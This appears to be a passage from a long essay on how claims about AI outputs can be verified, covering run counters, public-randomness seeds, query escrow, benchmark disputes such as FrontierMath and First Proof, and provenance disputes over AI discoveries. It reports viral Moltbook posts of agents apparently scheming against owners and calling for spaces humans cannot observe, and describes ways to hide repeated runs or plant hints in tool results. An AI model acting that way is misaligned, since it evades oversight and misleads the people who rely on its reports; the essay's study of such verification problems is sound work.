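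The firm would log a commitment to each request before sending it. Customers could count the firm's entries but not read the requests. They would accept a verdict only from a run the firm had registered beforehand, and ask for the result of every registered run. If the model draws a fresh random answer each time, nine unregistered runs don't improve the firm's chances on a registered tenth run. At most, the firm learns from them how to word the request.

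Alimoğlu built a log of this kind on a blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls. The system gives each recorder's entries rising sequence numbers and requires each entry to refer to the previous one. It also accepts only one entry per recorder for the same task, step and input. But the recorder supplies the task description, so the firm could file ten runs under ten descriptions. It could also use two recorders. The one-entry limit would also prevent an honest firm from recording a second attempt at the same step if its first attempt failed.

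A log's operator might also show different people different logs. The customers could see a version that lists one run by the firm, while the firm's auditor sees one that lists all ten. Each version has a valid signature and only grows, so both the customers' and the auditor's checks pass.

The groups can expose this by comparing roots. If the operator has signed two different roots for a log of the same length, the signatures prove that it kept two versions. But somebody has to make the comparison. Independent witnesses could check each new root against the previous one and sign it, and customers could accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. The firm would then need to corrupt the witnesses as well as the operator.

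Alimoğlu describes a related problem in which a recorder that is temporarily offline can sign two conflicting histories and later submit only one to the shared log. The signatures would prove the deception if both histories came to light, but the log alone would not reveal it.

### Hardware counters

If the firm runs an open model in an enclave on its own server, no outside provider handles the requests, so the measured program would have to count them. The count would be lost whenever the machine restarted unless the program saved it somewhere.

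Saving the count to an ordinary disk is not safe, because the firm could copy the disk while the count is zero, run the model, and restore the copy if the verdict is bad. The program would then start again from zero and produce another receipt for "run 1". Encrypting the saved count doesn't help, because the firm can restore the old encrypted copy without reading it. Restoring a snapshot of a whole virtual machine also resets the count.

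A monotonic counter is a number stored in hardware that can go up but never down. The program would use it as follows:

1. It raises the counter from 0 to 1.
2. It runs the model.
3. It signs a receipt with the answer and the number 1.
4. If someone restores the earlier copy of the disk, the counter stays at 1, and the next run becomes number 2.

The program has to raise the counter before it runs the model. If it raised it afterwards, the firm could read the verdict and cut the power before the number changed. With the counter raised first, a crash uses up a number, which the firm then has to explain to its customers.

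The counter covers only one chip, so the firm could buy a second server and count from zero there. The receipt has to identify the chip, and the customers need to know in advance which chip the firm will use. A firm that extracts the chip's signing key, as researchers did in 2025, can sign any count. Keeping the count on another organisation's server would make it harder to forge, since the firm could not restore that server's old state. The customers would then have to trust the other organisation, and the enclave would have to contact it before every run.

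### Seeds from public randomness

Another approach is to make repeated runs useless. A firm that picks its own seed can keep trying new ones until it gets a clean verdict. The seed could instead come from the request and a public random number that nobody knows yet:

seed = H(request, public random number)

Such numbers can come from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new one at set times. On Monday the firm publishes a commitment to its request and says it will use the number the beacon publishes at noon on Friday. When the number appears, the firm's software computes the seed, and the provider runs the model with it and includes the seed in the signed record. An auditor who has the request can recompute the seed and check that it matches. If the firm sends the request ten times, all ten runs use the same seed and should give the same answer.

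*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) uses a similar method against providers that keep retrying until a sampled proof misses the false part of a computation. In its test with GPT-2, a small early model, each retry took 12.5 milliseconds. A number published after the commitment stops this retrying, but only if the rules around it are strict.

Seeds would need the same rules. The firm must not register a hundred versions of the request before Friday and present only the one that turned out well, or choose afterwards which day's number to use. A retry must count towards the original request, even if the firm gives it a new identifier. Lim and Yong also note that a date on the beacon's number doesn't prove when the firm made its commitment, so someone has to record the commitment independently before the number appears. A firm that gets a bad verdict could still say nothing, so the record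 should show that it missed its deadline.

Even with a public seed, customers could therefore still count published commitments, which anyone can see, but that would not be a count of runs inside the firm.

The method is also useful when the provider is the claimant. In Song's proposed proof system, the user and the provider each contribute a number to the response. The guarantee doesn't cover a provider that tries different numbers of its own, which has small effects on how the model picks its words. Using a later public number would remove that choice.

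A provider would have to accept seeds from outside, and its software would have to give the same answer each time. Rounding differences can change an answer even when the seed is the same, as checks by seeded re-execution show. The firm could exploit this by repeating the request, hoping the model picks a different word where two were almost equally likely. The provider could prevent this by storing its first answer and returning it whenever it receives the same request and seed again.

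### Runs outside the counter's scope

Opening a second account is the easiest way around a provider's run counter. An employee or contractor could also use a personal account, where the count would start at 1. The provider could count runs by verified company instead, but it would miss people it doesn't know are linked to the company. It could also search all accounts for the same code, but the company could avoid a match by renaming a few variables, and other customers might object to the provider searching their confidential requests.

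The firm could also ask one model from each of ten providers once, then publish only a verdict that approved the software. Every counter would show a single run. If each model cleared flawed software 20% of the time and their errors were independent, the firm would have the same 89% chance of getting a clean verdict as with ten hidden runs of one model. Models probably share some errors, which would lower the chance somewhat. A public seed wouldn't prevent this, because different models give different answers from the same seed.

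With open weights, the firm can download a model and try thousands of prompts on its own machine without anyone outside knowing. Even if its customers accept only a counted run from an outside service, the firm can test prompts privately first. Suppose it finds a wording that gets a clean verdict in 80% of runs on flawed software and 95% on sound software. It sends that wording to the counted service once. The counter correctly shows one run, but a clean verdict is only about 1.2 times as likely for sound software as for flawed software.

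If the counted service uses an open model that the firm can also run, and lets the firm choose the seed, the firm can test seeds privately until one gives a clean verdict, then use that seed for the counted run. Taking the seed from public randomness released later prevents this, but the firm could still choose a favourable wording. Fixing the wording beforehand helps only if the firm didn't write it after testing privately.

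### Who could widen the scope

A counter covers only the runs within its scope, so customers need to know the scope to interpret the number. A signed statement of "ten runs by this company on all our models in September" may be more reassuring than "one run in this project", because the second excludes any runs outside that project.

A provider can extend its count from one project to a whole company and all of the provider's models. A count across several providers would require them to report runs to a shared log and agree on how to recognise when their customers are the same company. The providers are competitors and may not want to reveal how much their customers use them. The log could hide the details from everyone except an auditor, but the providers would still have to join.

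Customers can cover some of the remaining runs by contract. They could require the firm to declare every run it made on the software with any model, including its own copies of open models, and to pay a penalty if the declaration is false. A signature can't prove that the declaration is complete, but an employee who knows about nine undisclosed runs could reveal them, and the firm has to take that risk into account.

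States might one day account for computing use on a much larger scale. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how governments could check that every use of known AI data centres is accounted for and that nobody has hidden others. The methods include security features in chips, devices that monitor the chips from outside, and whistleblower programmes. They conclude that parties could probably get around the chip features and monitoring devices until research has advanced a long way.

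Their methods are meant for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. The firm could generate ten reviews with a small open model on a single machine, so the methods would not count these runs even if every government took part.

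## Query escrow: fixing the question before the answer exists

Even with a perfect run counter, the firm could wait to see the answers before deciding which of them count. It can no longer do this if it deposits its question and its rules before the answer exists, either with a third party or as a commitment. "Query escrow" has no standard meaning, but here it means such a deposit.

Some similar proposals fix the record later. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) would have an organisation commit the query, the answer and a machine-checkable proof to an append-only log after getting the answer but before acting on it. This works for the paper's examples, such as tax calculations, because the proof shows that the answer follows the published rules, however many attempts it took. A review of control software comes with no such proof, so if the firm committed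 only after getting the answer, it could collect ten verdicts and commit the most favourable one.

### A deposit for the control software

With invented details, the firm's deposit might look like this:

```
Deposited:       7 September 2026
Files:           all 40 source files of release 4.2, root hash 9c1e07...
System prompt:   none
Prompt:          "Review the attached code. A critical flaw is one that
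                 could injure an operator or disable the safety cut-off.
                 List every critical flaw. End with one line, either
                 VERDICT: FLAW or VERDICT: NO FLAW."
Model:           example-model-2026-06-01, from provider.example
Settings:        temperature 1, no tools, no earlier turns
Runs:            5, each a new conversation, on 14 September
Reading rule:    only the last line counts
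Failed runs:     a run with no verdict line counts as FLAW
Result:          "passed" if at least 4 of the 5 runs end in NO FLAW
Earlier trials:  2 runs of this prompt on release 4.1, none on 4.2
Publication:     this deposit and all 5 replies on 21 September,
                 whatever the result
Salt:            e81b5f...
```

Most of these entries remove a choice that the firm could make after seeing the replies. Without the definition of "critical", for example, it could decide that a flaw the model had found was only serious. Without the result rule, it could get one clean verdict out of five and announce that the model had approved the software. If the runs are independent and the model has the assumed error rates, sound software passes under the rule about 92% of the time and flawed software less than 1% of the time.

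The temperature affects how much the firm could learn beforehand. If the service always repeats its answers exactly at temperature zero, the firm could learn how all five deposited runs will end from a single private run. At temperature 1, it would learn only something about the odds.

On 21 September, a customer or auditor would hash the deposit and compare the result with the hash recorded on 7 September. They would then check that the five answers date from 14 September and belong to the deposited request. This requires signed transcripts or, since the large providers don't sign them, a notary who witnessed the sessions. Finally, they would apply the reading rule.

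The deposit doesn't prevent the firm from making fifty runs on 14 September and showing the best five. A run counter would reveal the extra runs. Alternatively, the firm could list five exchange numbers in the deposit, one for each run. If the provider refused to accept the same number twice, there could be only five valid records.

### Who keeps the deposit

The cheapest method is to publish only a hash of the text in a public append-only log, with a random string called a salt added before hashing so that outsiders can't guess the contents. The firm doesn't have to trust anyone else with the text. But only the firm can open the deposit, and if it loses the file, or claims to have lost it, customers are left with a 64-character hash that they can't check against anything.

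An independent holder, such as a university or a standards body, could keep a full copy of the text. It could reject a deposit that doesn't state the number of runs, and publish the text on 21 September if the firm stays silent. But it could also leak the text or secretly let the firm replace it. Publishing the hash as well prevents secret replacement.

The firm can guard against leaks by encrypting the deposit and dividing the key among several holders. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The firm picks a random number, say 4, and gives the holders the values of 7 + 4*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. The first two holders can see that the value rises by 4 at each step, so it must be 7 at *x* = 0. If the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed number, one holder alone learns nothing, because any key could have produced that holder's value.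 Real systems do the same with much larger numbers. Two holders can still conspire to open the deposit early, and if two lose their shares, nobody can open it.

The fourth option is to encrypt the file so that it can't be opened until a set time. One version relies on a calculation that takes a known number of steps and can't be divided among many computers. Computers get faster, though, so the opening date is only an estimate. In 1999 Ron Rivest of MIT set a puzzle that was meant to take about 35 years, and the programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. A newer version uses a network of organisations that jointly publish a signature at fixed times. Anyone can encrypt a file so that a particular future signature opens it. The date is exact, but a large enough group of the organisations could open the file early, and the file stays shut if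 the network closes down first.

Timed encryption also doesn't guarantee that the file contains anything useful. The firm could encrypt gibberish, and customers would find out only on the opening date.

### Keeping questions from the developer

A deposit can stop the claimant from changing the question, and it can hide the question from the provider so the provider can't prepare for it. The firm's customers mainly need the first protection, because the provider has little interest in how one firm's software fares. Hiding the question matters more when an AI company cites its own model's answers. If its staff see the questions early, they can train the model on them or work out the answers themselves.

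A question is no longer hidden once someone sends it to the model developer's servers. Scale AI, which runs leaderboards with private prompts, therefore announced in 2024 that it would rank a model only the first time its developer encountered the prompts. Under this rule a developer can't submit a model, study the logged prompts and return with a better score. But a later model from the same developer needs new prompts, which are expensive to write.

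The dispute over FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, was about who else could see the hidden questions. The research organisation Epoch AI built the collection and kept all but a few samples private. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the collection and had access to much of it. The first version of Epoch's paper did not mention the funding, and critics complained that mathematicians had written problems without being clearly told who was paying or who would see their work. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, February 2026) still described OpenAI as having access to some of the problems and solutions.

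Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on these problems. But outsiders had only a verbal promise to rely on, and a developer can benefit from such problems without training on them, for instance by using them to choose between versions of a model. Epoch responded by withholding the solutions to another 50 problems. It would be suspicious if a model did much better on the problems whose solutions its developer had than on these 50. The comparison is coarse, because a model with a true success rate of 25% on such problems would often score anywhere between 13% and 37% on a set of 50.

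An enclave could keep the evaluator's questions secret from the developer and the developer's model secret from the evaluator. OpenMined presented this approach at a workshop in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. The evaluator and the developer first agree on a program and check the enclave's attestation that it is running that program. The evaluator then sends in its encrypted questions, and the developer sends in its encrypted weights. The program runs the test and releases only the score.

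Both sides have to inspect the program carefully, because a program that released the model's full answers could reveal the questions to the developer. Confidential computing may also not work for the models people most want to test. According to the workshop report, it is currently typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

### First Proof

Abouzaid and his ten co-authors took almost the opposite approach from FrontierMath. On 5 February 2026 they published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted until late on 13 February. Each answer was a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online. Anyone could put the questions to any AI system and later read the answers.

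Keeping the answers secret took more than encrypting them. The team had tried about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI. It had opted out of training, but understood that Google would keep the queries for three days and OpenAI for 30. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that a web archive held a proof sketch for the first question, taken from the website of the team member who wrote it. A nearly identical proof for the ninth question also existed. The models the team tried still failed on the first question but solved the ninth, so that success may reflect their ability to search more than their mathematical ability.

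The encryption was meant to stop participants from copying the official proofs. A participant could show that it hadn't copied them by submitting its answers before the deadline. Google DeepMind e-mailed its answers to the organisers 52 minutes before the official solutions appeared. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company could not get internal permission to publish in time. Abouzaid later confirmed publicly that the answers had existed before the deadline. The organisers thus acted as an independent holder, but they could vouch only for what they had received. The e-mail mistakenly included one file under the wrong name and left out another, which the team supplied later.

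The e-mail fixed the answers, but Feng and colleagues had not deposited a method for choosing them beforehand. They ran two versions of their agent, Aletheia, and used their own expertise to help choose a preferred solution for each problem. Most of the experts they consulted judged six of these solutions correct. By the same assessments, one version alone would have scored four and the other five. The team disclosed all this and asked whether people should be allowed to pick the best of several attempts, since doing so could give "a potentially huge performance advantage".

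OpenAI published its proof attempts at midnight, just as the official answers came out. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts to present, and that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising. OpenAI first counted problem 2 among its likely successes, then withdrew that claim, leaving at least five likely successes. OpenAI did not give the number of attempts for each problem, so readers can't work out how often the model would have succeeded in one try.

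### The later rounds of First Proof

For the second round, the organisers took control of the runs. According to Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, the procedure was as follows:

1. Mathematicians submitted problems they had solved but not published, and agreed not to discuss them with any AI system outside a controlled setting.
2. Each author wrote down in advance what was new about the proof, how it worked and how hard the problem was.
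3. The organisers tried the problems on several models through a service set to retain no data. They left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the systems they later tested, because it wasn't available on those terms.
4. Each competing team handed over its software. The organisers ran it on a fresh machine, with one attempt, a limit of 24 hours and no human help.
5. Referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the organisers published everything on 10 June.

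None of the models in step 3 solved any of the final ten problems. The scores therefore show how systems did on problems that several good models had already failed to solve, not on research problems in general.

Step 2 fixed part of the interpretation beforehand. Richard Schwartz had submitted a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that he had already proved. He wrote that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. He added that a correct solution unlike his own would impress him greatly. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof. Without his statement, a company could have presented the result as an AI solving a problem that had taken a mathematician four years.

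The rules did change a little once the answers existed. Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions, which passed, from major ones, which failed. The organisers told them to ask whether they would trust an expert to fix the error without checking the result. Since the referees didn't know which system had written which answer, it would have been hard to use this rule to favour a particular system.

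The best system, ProofCouncil, produced no answer to problem 6 because connections to OpenAI's service kept timing out. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports six correct answers out of ten, but excludes problem 6 from further analysis as uninformative about the system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), by a different team, keeps it in the total. The success rate is 60% with problem 6 included and 67% without it, and both choices are defensible. This is why the firm's deposit has an entry for failed runs.

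Even the count of six isn't certain. The organisers' announcement of the third round implies that ProofCouncil had solved seven, and Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) gives "six or seven". The difference may arise because ProofCouncil's developers relied on the referees' recommendations, while the organisers' editorial board issued its own verdicts. A deposit should therefore also name the person whose judgement decides the result.

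| | First round (February) | Second round (June) | Third round (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | participants | organisers | organisers |
| Attempts per problem | no limit | one | one |
| Human help | not verified | none | none |
| Grading | informal discussion online | about 30 expert referees | about 30 expert referees |
| Best result | 6 of 10, by Google's own count | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

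In its third round, First Proof (2026) tested five systems between 2 and 5 October. ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven for $36. Every answer from a system based on the open model Kimi K3 contained major errors. The organisers also introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one.

"One attempt" here means one submission. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five models that ProofCouncil uses, and ProofCouncil can call them many times before it submits an answer. The organisers publish the logs and costs, so these extra runs aren't hidden, and anyone who cites the nine solutions can also cite the $1,888 cost.

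First Proof also takes money from companies whose systems it tests. It says donations from Anthropic and OpenAI are unrestricted, and in the second round it ruled out using such donations to pay its board or editors. First Proof disclosed its donors along with its results, whereas OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public late.

Few claimants could do all this. The second round took three months and the help of 30 referees to produce ten questions that the organisers can't reuse. The firm could copy the easier parts, such as letting someone else start the run.

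### Many deposits, one revealed

Suppose a forecaster wants to appear to have predicted ten future yes-or-no events correctly. The forecaster writes a forecast for each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes, deposits a salted hash of each one, and after the events reveals only the forecast that turned out right. Its hash and date are genuine, but the forecaster didn't need to know anything about the events to get a perfect record.

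The firm could use the same trick by depositing 100 versions of its prompt, running all of them, and revealing one that passed. Under the four-out-of-five rule, flawed software passes a single test less than 1% of the time, but with 100 independent tests it would pass at least one about 49% of the time.

Counting the entries in the public log may not expose a forecaster who commits to 1,024 forecasts and reveals only the winning one. A hash tree can combine all the forecasts into one root, so the forecaster needs to publish only that root. The forecaster can then reveal the winning forecast with ten neighbouring hashes, which let anyone verify it against the root. These hashes are not suspicious in themselves, because honest timestamping services also use hash trees to date thousands of unrelated documents with one published root.

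Customers can protect themselves by agreeing with the firm on a single custodian for its deposits and ignoring any made elsewhere. The custodian would number the deposits, accept only complete documents, and eventually open them all. The firm could still make more deposits through a subsidiary or a friendly consultant, so the custodian also has to check who is behind each one.

If a forecaster leaves out the salt, anyone can recover the forecast by hashing all 1,024 possible lists of yes-or-no answers, which takes a fraction of a second. The firm's full prompt would be harder to guess, but a competitor who knew its usual template might need to try only a few release numbers.

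### Twelve predictions with one hash

A commitment also fails if someone can produce two texts with the same hash. In November 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger showed this with a hash method called MD5. They prepared twelve PDF files that all had the same hash, each naming a different winner of the 2008 US presidential election. They published the hash, claiming that they had used a PlayStation 3 to predict the winner and were withholding the prediction to avoid influencing voters.

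They had exploited a known weakness in MD5. Starting from files with different contents, they computed extra blocks of data that made the hashes match, and placed the blocks where a reader of the PDF wouldn't see them. They revealed the trick straight away because they wanted to persuade people to stop using MD5.

Counting deposits would not have helped, because there was only one hash. Nor would a salt, because the person making the commitment chooses it and could hide the extra blocks in a string that is supposed to look random. The remedy is to use a hash method for which nobody knows how to produce such pairs, such as SHA-256, and to require any claimant who still insists on MD5 to explain why.

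### Private rehearsal

Like a run counter, a deposit doesn't reveal prompts that the firm tried privately on an open model before choosing the most lenient one. The deposit has an entry for earlier trials, but customers can't verify what the firm writes there.

A better protection is to let someone else write the question, as First Proof does. For the control software, the order could be:

1. The customers' auditor writes the prompt and publishes a salted hash of it.
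2. The firm publishes the root hash of its finished release.
3. The auditor reveals the prompt.
4. An independent party runs the deposited number of reviews.

The firm fixes its code before it sees the prompt, so it can't adapt the code to the wording, for instance by adding comments that answer the prompt's specific questions. The auditor can't tailor the prompt to the code either. The firm can still rehearse with its own prompts, and customers benefit if it finds and fixes real flaws this way. But the firm could also use rehearsals to find comments that mislead the model under almost any prompt, so the auditor still has to read the code for such comments.

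If the prompt leaks between the first and third steps, the protection is lost even though the hashes will still match. Fewer people should know the prompt than would in a normal procurement process, and the time between the steps should be short.

### Deposits that nobody opens

The firm may say nothing if its software fails. Medicine has long faced this problem, because researchers must register many clinical trials before they start. US law requires sponsors to post the results of many trials on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. In a study published in The Lancet in 2020, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report results. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but regulators had not imposed any.

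Registration didn't make the sponsors publish, but it let people count the missing results, because the public could see who had registered each trial and when its results were due. A bare hash in a log shows neither, so the firm's deposit should have an open part, with the firm's name, the software release and the publication date, and a sealed part with the prompt. If 21 September passes without a result, customers should assume that the software failed.

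Researchers also publish results that differ from their registered plans. Another team led by Goldacre compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with what the researchers had said they would measure. In 58, it found discrepancies that it thought needed a correction. The plans were available to the journals' editors and reviewers, who either had not compared them with the results or had not objected to the differences. A deposit for the control software would be just as ineffective if customers saw the words "registered in advance" and checked nothing else.

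Some evidence suggests that registration changes results when people take it seriously. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of 25 published later, only two did. Other things changed over the same period, including the standard treatments researchers compared new ones against, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But one would expect a drop if some of the earlier researchers had picked their main measure after seeing the data.

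## What a genuine record leaves open: human help, truth, sincerity and independence

Suppose the firm with the control software deposited its question in advance, the provider signed and counted the five runs, and a proof of inference ties each verdict to a known model. Four of the five verdicts are clean. The customers now know what the model answered, but they still don't know whether the safety cut-off works. They also don't know how much of the review was the model's own work, since the firm's engineers may have given it test results and hints.

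### What a signature covers in an agent run

When an AI agent uses a tool, the model only writes the tool call. Software outside the model runs the search or program and sends the result to the model in a new request. If the provider signs every request and response, the signature is evidence that the model wrote the responses. The requests contain text from elsewhere, including tool results, retrieved documents and human hints, and the signature is not evidence that this text is accurate or genuine.

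A search that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 involved all of these. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) claims that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA, and it occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene sits next to a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, similar to the row in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases in 21 hours. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, so the claim of novelty concerned the repeats and a partner gene.

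Anthropic doesn't sign its answers for outsiders. The table shows what signatures on every request and response would have proved. Its steps come from SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* and from The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which republished a New York Times report.

| Step in the search | Source of the text | What a signature would establish |
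|---|---|---|
| Instruction to look for new reverse transcriptases, with five examples | Anthropic's scientists | The model received these words and examples |
| DNA sequences | Databases | The model received these letters, whether or not they match the database |
| Order to inspect the stretch in front of an odd group of genes | One agent | The model wrote it |
| Remark that the stretch contains repeats, perhaps like CRISPR | A second agent | The model wrote it |
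| Number and spacing of the repeats | The second agent | The model wrote these figures, whether or not they are right |
| Results of a literature search | A search tool | The model received these results, whether or not the search was thorough |
| Report to the scientists | The second agent | The model wrote it |
| Laboratory experiments | Anthropic's scientists | Nothing |

Anyone can check some of this without a signature by downloading the same sequence from a public database and counting the repeats. The literature search is harder to reproduce because search indexes change. An empty result is also weak evidence about what biologists know but haven't published.

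Someone who wanted a discovery to look autonomous could also move a hint from the prompt into a tool result, for example by adding "check for repeats" to a data file. The signed record would then list the hint as database output. To expose this, the database's operator would have to sign its results too, or a notary would have to witness the download. The provider might also run searches that the user never sees. Guan lists hidden retrieval and hidden prompts among the things an AEX signature can't rule out.

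### The dispute over the enzyme system

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings, but it had used Anthropic's models for three years, and Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes with Claude. The New York Times reviewed messages, figures and conversations that seemed to show that Claude had been extensively involved in his research.

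Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system. It added that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

Mestre does not claim to have proof, but he offers two explanations in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries CNN's reporting. Information about his work may have reached the model in training, or Anthropic's scientists may have put more prior knowledge and direction into the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He thinks the second is more plausible.

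A complete signed record of the search would help a lot in assessing the second explanation. SMARTmania reports that the instructions didn't mention repeats, but according to The Irish Times, Anthropic's scientists did not describe their precise prompts. The record would show those prompts and the five example enzymes. It would not show why the scientists chose these five, or whether they had learned where to look from an earlier search. Checking for an earlier search would require a run counter.

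Some human knowledge shapes a task without appearing in the transcript. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. They knew which family of enzymes was worth searching, and they could recognise a good report from an agent.

No mechanism that records a run can confirm or rule out the explanation involving training. An enclave measurement or a proof of inference can identify the model's weights, but not the text they were trained on. If Mestre had signed transcripts of his own chats, he could prove that Anthropic's service had received his drafts before the search, but not that anyone had trained a model on them. To check that, an investigator would need the training data or a trustworthy record of it made at the time.

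Two groups that search the same data can also make the same discovery without a leak. Mestre concedes that coincidences happen. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system. The public evidence fits coincidence at least as well as it fits a leak.

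### Posing as an AI agent

In the enzyme dispute, critics suspect that people contributed more than the announcement stated. On Moltbook, people passed off their own work as an AI's. The site opened in January 2026 as a social network where only AI agents could post and humans could watch. People widely shared posts in which agents appeared to scheme against their owners or start religions, as evidence of what AI systems do when left alone.

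MIT Technology Review reported that a person posing as an agent had written one of the best-known posts, a call for spaces that humans could not observe. Reece Rogers of Wired also posed as an agent and posted on the site. The security company Wiz, which had found the site's database open to outsiders, counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents. It found nothing on the site that checked whether an account belonged to an AI.

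In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The agents typically ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggested that a person had stepped in. Of six viral episodes, three began with accounts that posted irregularly and one with an account whose pattern was mixed. The accounts behind the other two had posted too little to classify. This evidence is indirect, because a person could schedule posts at regular intervals and pass for an agent.

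If a provider had signed each post, the site could have rejected text that someone typed directly into it. An owner could still have dictated the post word for word, much as the firm could dictate its verdict in the system prompt. The requests would reveal this, but many owners would not want to publish them.

### Answers that can be checked on their own

Anyone can check some answers, such as a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, without knowing where they came from. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2026 Anthropic had Claude write a version in Lean, which took 11 days and came to 13 million lines.

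Nobody could read that much code with care, but a verifier only has to establish three things:

1. Lean accepts every step.
2. The proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. An author who adds the theorem itself as an axiom can "prove" it in one line.
3. The formal statement means what its name suggests. A file called "Fermat's Last Theorem" might state only the case where *a*, *b* and *c* are all equal, which is trivial because *a*ⁿ + *a*ⁿ is always larger than *a*ⁿ.

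According to Anthropic, Lean accepted the proof, which uses only the three standard axioms, and a comparison program confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had started a community project to formalise the same theorem, also endorsed the proof.

The transcripts of Claude's work don't affect whether the proof is valid, but they bear on Anthropic's claim that Claude worked "largely autonomously". The company discloses that Tianyi Peng, the researcher behind the project, occasionally gave instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon, and that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators had built to record which theorems depend on which. DAPLab, Peng's laboratory at Columbia University, credits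 the platform with making the proof possible. The laboratory has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's account of the failed attempts supports the claim. Anyone who cites the proof as evidence of what Claude can do should therefore mention the platform.

Customers can check the firm's review on its own only if it is unfavourable. When the model reports a flaw in a certain line, an engineer can try to reproduce the fault there. A clean verdict is a claim that no flaw exists, so there is no particular line to inspect and customers have to depend on how reliable the model is.

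The firm could ask for an answer that is easier to check, such as a formal proof that the program always sends the stop command within 50 milliseconds of a sensor signal. A proof checker could confirm the proof no matter who wrote it. But the proof would cover only that property, and it would assume that the sensor and the motor behave as specified.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers can verify those results without knowing who or what wrote them, by running the checker and confirming that the formal statement matches the claim. To judge the others, they have to work through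 the argument or trust the model and OpenAI's own review.

The first withdrawals came a day later. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction in two others derived from it. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised another 14. Infobae credits outside experts with catching the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

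Experts can't quickly make up for missing formal proofs. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts related to number theory, his speciality. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been formally verified.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that even a formally verified result may not be new. OpenAI researchers credited GPT-5 with solving ten Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing work, so the announcement would have been wrong even if every proof had been correct. The problems were listed as open on a website, but The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the listing meant only that the site's owner, Thomas Bloom, didn't know of a solution.

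Provenance matters more for deciding who deserves credit for the manuscripts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure, but lists exceptions, including a result on the Riemann zeta function whose write-up people had edited for readability. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that a panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind such results. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published neither the prompts nor the model's name.

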